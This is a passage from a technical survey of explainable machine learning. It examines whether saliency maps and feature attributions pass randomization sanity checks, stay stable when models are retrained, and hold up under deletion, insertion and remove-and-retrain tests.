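This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the weights, since a method that ignored them could not have picked out the espresso. It is weaker evidence that the method is accurate, because Yona and Greenfeld present example maps, and Adebayo and colleagues warned against judging maps by eye. Guided Backpropagation also gives a score of zero to the second feature in the small ReLU network discussed earlier, although that feature changes the output. The dispute over MNIST and ImageNet would be easier to settle if someone blanked out the same pixels for the trained and random networks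 and compared the effects on their outputs.

Results for other methods depend on the task as well. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, repeated the tests with an Inception v3 network that detected abnormalities in medical images. Grad-CAM's maps changed a great deal, but the plain gradient's maps did not, although that method had passed in the original study. Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized BERT, a language model that they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The integrated gradients scores changed clearly even with the multiplier. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores for those numbers lets positive and negative scores cancel, so little of the input's pattern is left.

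### How much does randomizing the top layers change?

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise a related objection to the cascading test. After its first steps, only the top of the network is random, so we can write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the layers that still have trained weights and g is the random layers above them. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, g can't respond to it either, whatever its weights. A faithful map should therefore score that pixel zero both before and after the randomization, so the two maps have to agree there.

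They show this by randomizing the layers above the twelfth in VGG-16, another convolutional network. LRP maps of the partly randomized network still showed the surface of a lake and a patch of grass as unimportant, and the outline of a fish and the features of a face were still visible. Much of the same structure appeared when they explained only the output of the untouched layers.

Regions that strongly activate the trained layers will also usually dominate the random layers. Suppose a neuron in a random layer receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every activation in one group is at least K times as large as every activation in the other. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, if the stronger group makes a positive contribution, the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it with a probability of at most ½ − arctan(K)/π, which is about 3% for K = 10.

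Some networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unaltered. Binder and colleagues randomized a ResNet-34 layer that has such a bypass and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes were still strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map was also almost the same as before. A faithful map should hardly change if the network has hardly changed, but ranking methods by how much their maps change would put LRP lower for this.

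This objection is convincing for partial randomization but explains less about the end of the cascade, when every layer has been randomized. A fully random network still has a bypass and the same general arrangement of filters, but it has lost the learned features. Even at that stage, Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed in the original experiments.

Those experiments are also open to some doubt. In *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, Sriram and Conati (2023) write that Adebayo referred them to a paper in which Sixt and colleagues report that the original code for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM was flawed. A flaw could have exaggerated the result, but it probably didn't create it. Using a different implementation, Sriram and Conati still found these two methods the least sensitive of seven on three of five networks. Binder and colleagues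 also found Guided Backpropagation less sensitive than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

### Noise, signs and thresholds

How one measures the similarity of two maps can decide which methods pass. For two patches A and B, SSIM is the product

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is the average score in a patch, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero. With both variances at 0.05 and C₂ at 0.0009, the second factor is then about 0.009, so the SSIM is close to zero and the noise gets an almost perfect result.

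Binder and colleagues prove that, if the covariance can't be negative, uncorrelated noise gives the lowest expected SSIM for patches with given averages. The gradients of deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so they have an advantage in this test that has nothing to do with faithfulness, whether similarity is measured by SSIM or by rank correlation.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured how large that advantage is. They averaged each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This made the maps of gradient-based methods considerably more similar before and after randomization, but barely affected those of Guided Backpropagation and one LRP variant. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise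 removed by averaging therefore seems to account for only a small part of the difference between methods.

Taking absolute values matters more for some methods than for others. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if one compares signed scores. The sign shows whether a pixel raised or lowered the output, so ignoring it discards part of the explanation. Normalization can also distort the comparison. If we rescale a map so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1, the scores (1, 2, 3, 100) become roughly (0, 0.01, 0.02, 1), and one extreme pixel leaves the other scores almost equal. Binder and colleagues suggest dividing by the square root of the average squared score instead.

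The measures give conflicting results even for Grad-CAM, one of the two methods that passed. On Inception v3, its SSIM after randomization was among the highest in the original study, close to that of the two methods that failed. If Adebayo and colleagues had used only SSIM, Grad-CAM would have looked just as insensitive.

The original study also set no threshold for how much a map has to change. Sriram and Conati chose one from earlier research in which people rated the quality of altered images. An SSIM of 0.99 or more corresponds to "excellent" similarity, so they counted a method as sensitive if its average SSIM was no higher than 0.99. They randomized single layers of five networks and tested seven methods on 900 ImageNet photographs, and every method passed, including Guided Backpropagation. This isn't surprising, because the threshold is so lenient that a method passes with an average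 SSIM of 0.97, which still counts as "good" similarity on the same scale.

### Attempts to repair the tests

Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs to the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps over noisy copies of the input. They also randomize from the input upward to avoid the problem of trained lower layers. They acknowledge that noise is arguably a property of an explanation method, in which case removing it before the test may give results that don't represent the maps users will see. Smooth MPRT also requires 50 times as many maps.

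Their second repair, Efficient MPRT, makes no direct comparison between maps. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures whether the explanation has become more complex. They sort a map's scores into bins and compute the entropy

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result of the test is (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e), with e the map of the trained network and ê the map of the random one. A higher number is better, on the theory that a random network's output is less certain and its explanation should be less orderly.

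Comparing entropies avoids the bias of SSIM, but entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are. If the map of a four-pixel strip changes from (3, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 3, 0), the measured change is zero, although the map now highlights a different pixel. It is also not obvious that every faithful explanation of a random network must be more complex than one of the trained network. The gradient of 2x₁ + x₂ is a list of two numbers before and after randomization, and neither list is more orderly.

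The new test reversed some of the old rankings. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues also included a random map as a control. It usually scored worse than under the original test, as it should, but in some settings it still beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP by a small margin.

To compare the tests, the researchers checked whether each test's results stayed stable under minor changes to the images or weights and changed under disruptive ones. They combined these checks into a reliability score between 0 and 1. In each of 16 combinations of data, network and explanation methods, one of the repaired tests scored highest. But the differences were often small compared with the variation between runs, and all the scores lay between 0.52 and 0.74, so neither repaired test looks reliable enough for ranking explanation methods.

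### Comparing random networks with each other

A simpler improvement is to add a control. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, present a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models that work on a network of linked grid points. They checked its explanations on a weather model's forecast for Hurricane Laura in 2020. They randomized all the weights at once, repeated this with five different sets of random numbers, and made four comparisons:

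- the trained model's explanation with those of the random models,
- the random models' explanations with each other,
- the trained model's explanation with the input data,
- the random models' explanations with the input data.

The second comparison shows how much similarity comes from the model's design and the input alone. With integrated gradients, the trained model's explanations resembled the random models' explanations less than the random models' explanations resembled each other. Results were similar for 50 randomly chosen forecasts, for the 50 with the largest errors, and for gradient times input. Maps from integrated gradients were also almost uncorrelated with the spatial pattern of the input, so the method was not just reproducing its input here, whereas with photographs it had seemed to do so.

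This control accounts for methods that return noise or constant maps. Pure noise gives a correlation near zero in both of the first two comparisons, and a gray square gives identical maps in both, so neither distinguishes the trained model from the random ones. But a faithful method can also fail to distinguish them. For a weighted sum of many features, the gradient is the list of weights, so two random models have unrelated gradients, and each is also unrelated to the trained model's. A gap between the comparisons is therefore good evidence that an explanation reflects training, but the absence of a gap is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

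Lucatelli and colleagues also faced the kind of bypass that Binder and colleagues describe, because their model copies the last known value of a variable directly into the forecast. Besides randomizing the weights, they removed inputs from the model and found that removing the highest-ranked ones changed the forecast most.

### What users can conclude from a pass or a fail

If a method gives the same map for a trained and a random network that demonstrably rely on different features, at least one of the maps is wrong. The method is then unsuitable for finding out what a network has learned, such as whether training has made it depend on a hospital's label in an X-ray. Without evidence that the networks rely on different features, matching maps are only a warning, because the similarity may come from the image, connections that bypass the randomized weights, or the processing of the scores.

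An explanation that fails this test can still highlight pixels that matter to the trained network. Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked regions of photographs with blurred copies, and the regions chosen by Guided Backpropagation affected the predictions more than those chosen by the gradient or integrated gradients. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) removed the top 20% of pixels on VGG-16, and Guided Backpropagation also scored higher (2.30) than integrated gradients (1.85) and a random ranking (1.59). However, they tuned Guided Backpropagation by choosing the best layer for it and did not tune integrated gradients. These results may be because edges and objects matter to almost any image classifier, so a map that depends little on a particular network can still highlight pixels that affect that network's predictions.

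If a method passes the test, its map depends on the weights in some way. Binder and colleagues argue that researchers should use the test only for this yes-or-no question, and that a method isn't better than another because its map changes more. Adebayo and colleagues likewise offered their tests as checks to run before using a method.

A worthless explanation can pass both kinds of test. Imagine a program that uses a network's weights, but not its biases, to seed a random number generator, and draws a saliency map from the resulting numbers. The map is the same every time we run the program on the same network, even if we add noise to the photograph. It also stays the same in the constant-shift test, which alters only biases. But it changes completely when we randomize any layer or retrain the network on shuffled labels. The map depends on every weight in the network, but to discover that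 its bright pixels mean nothing, someone would have to change those pixels in the photograph and look at the network's output.

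## Can an explanation survive retraining and still describe the model?

Developers often retrain the same kind of model on the same data. Because training involves chance, two runs can produce equally accurate models that rely on different features, yet many users expect the explanation to stay the same.

Suppose a lender's table has two almost identical columns, x₁ and x₂, with borrowers' incomes from two different forms. One training run produces the model 3x₁ and another produces 3x₂. The two models make nearly the same predictions, but changing x₁ alone affects only the first. A faithful explanation therefore ranks x₁ above x₂ for the first model and below it for the second. A ranking that is the same for both models is either wrong about one of them or a tie, which doesn't show which column either model uses.

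### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this example into a theorem. It concerns rankings of features by an overall score φⱼ(f), such as the average absolute SHAP value of feature j in model f. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model.
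- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

"Faithful" here means agreeing with a model's scores, so a faithful explanation correctly reports what the model relies on only if those scores are right. In theorems about the limits of complete and linear attribution methods, "complete" means that the scores add up to the model's output, but it doesn't mean that here.

The theorem assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property: for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j scores higher than k in some model f, and k scores higher than j in another model f′. In practice, these models are nearly equally accurate. The proof relies on the fact that a complete ranking must order j and k. If it puts j above k and is stable, it keeps that order for f′. But k scores higher in f′, so a faithful ranking would have to put k above j. A stable ranking that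 put k above j would contradict f in the same way.

The proof depends less on completeness than the paper's slogan, "pick two", implies. A ranking faithful to f must place j above k, and one faithful to f′ must place k above j, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both, even if it allows ties. Ties help only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, in which a ranking may tie features whose scores differ but may not reverse their order. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker definition when they later measure unfaithfulness.

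The Rashomon property follows from symmetry. If x₁ and x₂ play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping the two inputs in any model gives another model that is just as accurate on average and exchanges their scores. A training procedure that treats the two inputs alike is then equally likely to produce either ranking of their scores.

A strong correlation between two features isn't enough to make their ranking unstable under retraining. In a set of real loans from Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions as credit history did, and their order stayed stable when the model was retrained. The share of models that reverse the usual order is roughly Φ(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the gap between the two features' average scores, σ is the standard deviation of the difference across training runs,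 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is 50% when the gap is zero, 16% when the gap equals σ, and 2% when the gap is twice σ.

The core theorem, whose proof Caraker and colleagues verified by computer, needs only the Rashomon property, but their estimates of how far the scores diverge need much stronger assumptions. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For these models, they derive that the feature chosen first outscores its near-duplicate by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two. This assumes that a feature's score is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and that these counts follow a formula for idealized trees. At ρ = 0.9 the predicted factor is 5.3, but the ratio of split counts in their experiments was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending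 on tree depth. The computer check guarantees that the predicted factor follows from the assumptions, but not that real trees satisfy them.

### How often do rankings flip?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

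The paper describes 68% as a conservative lower bound on the share of unstable datasets, because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. A pair with a true flip rate of 10% has only a 32% chance of being flagged, and at 15% the chance is about 60%. But the survey can also overcount. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being flagged, and one flagged pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable. With 30 independent pairs of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90%. The figure is therefore a rough estimate, not a lower bound. It also doesn't mean that the most important feature changed in 68% of the datasets, since the unstable pair may be near the bottom of the ranking. Most of the data came from a benchmark collection, and tables from which developers have removed redundant columns may be more stable.

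The order of two features in an importance ranking can be very unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Of all 435 pairs of features, 37% had flip rates above 10% when each model had its own training and test patients, and 23% did when the test patients were the same. For neural networks the figure was 87%. Sampling error in SHAP explains little of that, because only 11% of pairs had flip rates above 10% when the researchers reran SHAP on a single network with different background samples. In a simulated lending system, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43% of rejected applicants.

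Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They compared the top-scoring features in explanations of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. For tabular data, the explanations generally agreed least when the starting weights differed, but the source of randomness made less difference for images.

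Explanations can survive retraining when the data offer few ways to separate the classes. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 language models per task with different seeds. When the name "John" or "James" decided a sentence's label, LRP's word scores were almost the same for every model, as faithful scores should be, since no other word separated the classes. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For sentences in that class, the average correlation between one model's scores and the mean of the others' fell to around 0.7. LRP can only score words that are present, so it had no decisive word to highlight.

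### What does an average over models describe?

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging absolute SHAP values over M models trained with different seeds. If a score has variance σ² across training runs, its average has variance σ²/M, so a real gap between two features becomes easier to detect as M grows. They recommend at least 25 models. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), finds that varying the seed alone removes most of the advantage of the feature chosen first when the true relationship is linear.

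Averaging over 25 models brought the flip rate below 1% in one experiment on synthetic data. In another, the rate fell from 16–19% for single models to 3–4%. Flip rates were higher on real data, at 16% for one pair of monthly credit card bills and 30% for the breast cancer pair. With 50 models the breast cancer pair stopped flipping, but the researchers had trained only 50, so every average contained the same models. Their formula implies that a flip rate of 5% would take about 120 models. If two features are exactly interchangeable, chance decides which average is slightly higher no matter how many models are used, so someone has to run a statistical test and declare a tie.

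Even a perfectly stable average may misdescribe the model in use. When both income columns equal 1 and the baseline is zero, the SHAP scores are (3, 0) for the model 3x₁ and (0, 3) for 3x₂. Their average is (1.5, 1.5), which is the correct explanation of a different model, 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. If the lender deploys 3x₁, the average gives x₂ half the credit although changing it does nothing. (Averages of absolute scores match the combined model only when the scores have the same sign in every model.)

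Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a class of models learns. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. The same applies to a rejected borrower who wants to know what to change, or an auditor checking whether the deployed model uses a leaked column. A scientist looking for genes that affect a disease cares less about which of several equally good models a training run happened to produce.

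*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction between two versions of the Shapley value. One version gives no credit to features the model doesn't use. The other accounts for correlations, so it can credit an unused feature that carries information about the used ones. On loan data, setting an applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages reduced the predicted risk of default much more when the ranking came from the version that ignores unused features. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the version that shares credit found more of the 40. The experiments didn't average over models, but whether averaging is appropriate also depends on whether the goal is to explain the model or the data.

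An average over seeds doesn't necessarily describe the data either, because it covers only the models that one training procedure tends to produce. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between their SHAP scores was below 0.5, and most of the disagreement was between different kinds of model, such as trees and linear models. Averaging over boosted trees can therefore give a stable answer that conflicts with the one from linear models. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) measures importance across all good models and across resampled data, since resampling changes which models count as good. In its experiments, this method recovered variables' true importance in the data-generating process more accurately than earlier methods did.

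An average can hide disagreement between models, so it helps to report the spread of the scores too. Apicella and colleagues suggest giving the standard deviation across models, or how often each feature is among the top few. In the lender's case, this would show that x₁ comes first in half of the models and last in the other half. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes reporting only the orderings on which the good models agree. Unlike an average, these orderings match the deployed model's scores if that model is among those compared.

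### Do models with different explanations behave differently?

Apicella and colleagues caution that different attributions don't prove that two models work differently. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) checks this by changing features and rerunning the models. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where testers who don't know a program's correct output can still check whether the output changes as it should when the input changes.

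They trained 85 models of six kinds to predict California house prices and 85 more to predict wine quality. They kept the models whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine, all based on decision trees. They explained each model with SHAP and LIME, shifted features by a fixed amount on 50 test inputs per dataset, and checked five expectations. The table gives the failure rates.

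| Expectation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature changes the output more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both outputs the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | – |
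| Shifting a low-scored feature changes neither the output nor the explanation much | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Shifting each of the top two features changes the output in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

When two models had different top features, they usually did not show the expected difference in sensitivity, and the results were close to those for random scores. Spieker and colleagues conclude that explanations of equally good models often differ because of the explanation method, not the models. But few comparisons were relevant to this conclusion, because SHAP gave different top features for only 10% of house-price model pairs and 12% of wine model pairs. LIME did so for 3% of the house-price pairs and almost none of the wine pairs.

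A correct explanation can also fail this test. At the input (1, 3), SHAP with a zero baseline gives the model 2x₁ + x₂ the scores (2, 3), so x₂ ranks first. The model 3.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ has the same output, 5, but its scores are (3.5, 1.5), so x₁ ranks first. Spieker and colleagues word their expectation in two ways. In one, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is, and this pair passes. In the other, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than to the other model's, and the pair fails, because 2x₁ + x₂ responds more to a shift in x₁ than to the same shift in x₂. Both sets of scores are correct, but they describe the effect of moving a feature to its baseline, not of shifting it by a fixed amount. Spieker and colleagues say that a failure calls for further analysis and doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is at fault.

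The invariance test for low-scored features has a similar weakness. If a feature is already at its baseline value, SHAP gives it a score of zero even if changing it would strongly affect the prediction. The test also counts a change in the explanation alone as a failure, so the failure rates of 26% to 33% don't measure how often the prediction changed. These rates are far lower than the 100% for random scores, but an auditor still shouldn't take a low score as proof that a model doesn't depend on a feature.

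LIME was easily the most stable method across models, ranking the same feature first for all 27 wine models on nearly every input. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature dominates all these models or LIME's simple local approximations hide differences between them. Someone could settle this by taking the inputs where SHAP and LIME rank different features first, setting each of those features to a reference value that is the same for every model, and comparing how much the predictions change.

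## What does removing or replacing a feature show?

An experimenter can test whether a model relies on a feature by changing the feature's value and rerunning the model. This does not require comparing explanations, but the result depends on the replacement value and on what else the experimenter removes at the same time.

### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, an experimenter removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. An insertion curve starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order. *RISE* (2018) proposed both as ways to check whether a saliency map shows the true cause of a classification, without relying on human judgment. A good ranking should make the deletion curve drop sharply, leaving a small area under it, and the insertion curve rise sharply, leaving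 a large area.

In the model 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3), the gradient ranks x₁ first and gradient times input ranks x₂ first. With zero standing for a removed feature, the curves are:

| Ranking | Deletion | Area | Insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ first (gradient times input) | 5, 2, 0 | 4.5 | 0, 3, 5 | 5.5 |
| x₁ first (gradient) | 5, 3, 0 | 5.5 | 0, 2, 5 | 4.5 |

Gradient times input performs best on both curves, as it must, because in a linear model each feature's score equals the drop in output when that feature is set to zero.

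The deletion and insertion curves can favor different maps on photographs. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real image and stays fairly close to it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image, such as a black rectangle. Spread-out maps tend to do better on insertion, and sharply focused maps on deletion.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with blanked-out pixels is unlike any image the network was trained on. If the output drops, the blanked-out pixels may have contained evidence for the label, or the network may just handle unfamiliar images badly.

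In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

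The intervention did cause the original network's fall to 0.5%, but we can infer little from it about which pixels carry the evidence for a label. Researchers have tried several solutions to this problem, which measure different things.

| Replacement | What the result measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed neutral value | The effect of that value on this model | The value may be unfamiliar to the model, or mean something to it |
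| Values from other inputs | The effect of values that occur in the data | Some combinations of values may be impossible |
| A neutral value, followed by retraining | How well a new model can do without the feature | The new model may rely on different features |

### How the baseline picks the winner

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the neutral value matters. They used eleven baselines, including a single color, added noise, local averages and shuffled pixels, to score more than 20,000 explanations of a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Under deletion, the ranking of attribution methods changed so much between baselines that someone could choose a baseline to make a favored method win.

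They also prove that the problem exists for linear models. When the baseline is zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and *RISE*'s own attribution method get the best possible deletion score. When removing a feature means adding random noise between 0 and 1 to it, they conclude that the plain gradient is best instead. The proof for noise seems to have a sign error. In the example above, the noise adds 0.5 to a feature on average, so adding it to x₁ first raises the output to 6, while starting with x₂ raises it only to 5.5. The gradient's ranking therefore gives the worse deletion score. If we subtract the noise, the gradient's ranking does give the better score, because the output falls to 4 and then 3.5, compared with 4.5 and then 3.5 for the opposite order. Either way, the best ranking under noise depends only on the slopes, whereas under a zero baseline it also depends on the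 features' values, so their main point still holds.

Insertion gave a much steadier ranking on the ResNet50, probably because a method could score well just by quickly making the images resemble real ones to the network. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, as judged by how close the network's internal state was to its state on any real image. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to real ones. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this didn't make the ranking stable.

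The existing baselines also involved a trade-off, since those that removed more information produced stranger images. The network often confidently predicted a class even for an image made up entirely of the baseline. Picard and colleagues instead searched for an image that sets the network's second-to-last layer to zero, so that the final layer receives only zeros. This baseline had a better trade-off than the others, but they measured removal by the size of the final outputs, which their search had already nearly fixed.

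### Borrowing values from other inputs

Resampling replaces a feature's value with its value in another input, drawn at random, and repeats this many times. Each replacement value, on its own, is therefore one that occurs in the data. Suppose x₁ in the linear example is 0 for half of the data and 2 for the other half. Resampling it changes the output from 5 to either 3 or 7. These changes average to zero, so we need to look at their size as well as their mean. Replacing x₁ with its average, 1, would leave the output unchanged and miss its reliance on x₁.

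Resampling can still create unrealistic combinations of values. If a lender's table has two nearly identical income columns, resampling one of them produces borrowers who report two very different incomes, and the model's output for them may not mean much. Drawing the new value only from borrowers with a similar second income avoids this, but then the value hardly changes.

The same problem arises when an image generator fills the gap to match its surroundings. Picard and colleagues discuss a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If the explanation correctly highlights the snow, the generator is likely to replace it with more snow, so the prediction stays the same and the correct explanation looks wrong.

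### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues address this problem with a method called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a saliency map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10 to 90% of pixels with the average color, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measured its accuracy on the altered test set. They treated a larger loss of accuracy as evidence of a better map. They trained five networks for each setting on three collections of photographs.

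The standard methods (gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, and SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

Retraining does solve the problem it was meant to solve. Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset with only four informative features out of 16 and tested a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until 75% of the features were gone, which showed that the ranking was useless.

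But the new network isn't the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if accuracy drops, the original network very likely used the missing pixels too. If accuracy doesn't drop, though, the original network may still have used them. Suppose the lender's model is 3x₁ and x₂ is a near-copy of x₁. A correct explanation ranks x₁ first. If we remove x₁ and retrain, the new model can use x₂ and predict just as well, so the correct explanation gets a poor score. ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the data, regardless of which features the original model used.

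Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution map can score better after losing all its information about the model. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin flips, and let the label equal x₁. Suppose the map ranks x₁ first in some cases and x₂ first in others, depending on the model. Removing x₂ leaves the label fully predictable from x₁, so the map scores poorly in those cases. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks x₁ first, removing the top feature always makes the label unpredictable. The new map therefore gets the best possible score, even though it is the same for every model.

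Something similar happens with photographs. Song and colleagues removed parts of bird pictures at random, without using the model to choose them, and then retrained it. They deleted either scattered pixels or a single rectangle of the same total area.

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

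Maps that mark solid patches for removal have an advantage in these tests, because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbors but not a missing head. When Song and colleagues blurred existing maps without using the model, scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant intended to reduce distortions in this kind of test.

Blurring can make a noisy map more accurate by averaging out errors, even though it can't add information about the model, so some of those improvements may reflect greater accuracy. The rectangles are better evidence of a bias. They also cast doubt on the 2018 ranking, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

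### When either feature is enough

Redundancy can also hide a model's reliance on a feature when the model isn't retrained. In max(x₁, x₂), which outputs the larger of its inputs, removing either feature alone at (1, 1) reveals no reliance on it. A useful comparison is min(x₁, x₂), which outputs the smaller input.

| Features left in place | max(x₁, x₂) | min(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
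| x₁ only | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The deletion curve is 1, 1, 0 for the first model and 1, 0, 0 for the second, whichever feature is removed first. The insertion curves are 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1. The curves show that either feature is enough in the first model and that both are necessary in the second. But the Shapley values are (½, ½) for both models, because each feature changes the output by 1 in one of the two possible orders and by 0 in the other.

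The curves can't rank x₁ against x₂ here, and they shouldn't, because the two features play identical roles. When there are many features, a curve can miss other redundant pairs because it follows only one order of removal. Finding every redundant group would require testing every combination of features.

### Does the prediction hold as more features appear?

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) treats an explanation as a set of selected features and calls it stable if the model predicts the same class from those features alone and from every larger set that contains them. This test runs the model on the selected features, unlike a comparison of two saliency maps, so an explanation can fail because the model's prediction changes.

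*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a failure. LIME selected patches of a photograph, and a vision transformer still recognized a loggerhead sea turtle from those patches alone. Revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

Checking every larger set is impossible in practice. If an image has 196 patches and the explanation selects a quarter of them, there are 2¹⁴⁷ sets to try. Xue and colleagues therefore settle for a guarantee that covers up to r extra features, and they alter the model to get it. The altered model averages its predictions over many copies of the input, each of which keeps any given feature with probability λ. Revealing one more feature affects only a fraction λ of the copies, so no class probability can move by more than λ. The prediction is certain to hold for up to

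r = (p_A − p_B) / 2λ

extra features, where p_A and p_B are the two highest class probabilities. With λ = 0.25, r can never exceed 2. A smaller λ gives a stronger guarantee but a less accurate model, and the guarantee says nothing about the original one.

Jin and colleagues keep the original model and estimate its stability rate, the probability that revealing a random set of up to r extra features leaves the prediction unchanged. About 150 random sets are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, however large the image. If none of 22 random sets changes the prediction, we can be 90% confident that at most a tenth of all such sets would, but some still might.

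In tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them beat a random selection. On a language model, the methods were harder to tell apart. LIME and SHAP have an advantage in this kind of test because they, like the test, blank out parts of the input.

An explanation that selects the whole input is stable by definition, so stability means little without a limit on size. Even a small stable set may include features that do nothing. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), x₁ and x₂ each pass alone, which shows that each is sufficient but not that either is necessary. Jin and colleagues' rate also compares the enlarged set with the selected one, not with the full image. If the selected patches produce the wrong class and the enlarged set produces the same class, the rate is still high, so users should first check that the selected features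 give the original prediction.

### A limit on SHAP and integrated gradients

If an attribution could tell us how the model would respond to a change, we wouldn't need to make the change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can't be trusted to do this. The class includes every method with two properties:

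- It is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the average output over the baseline.
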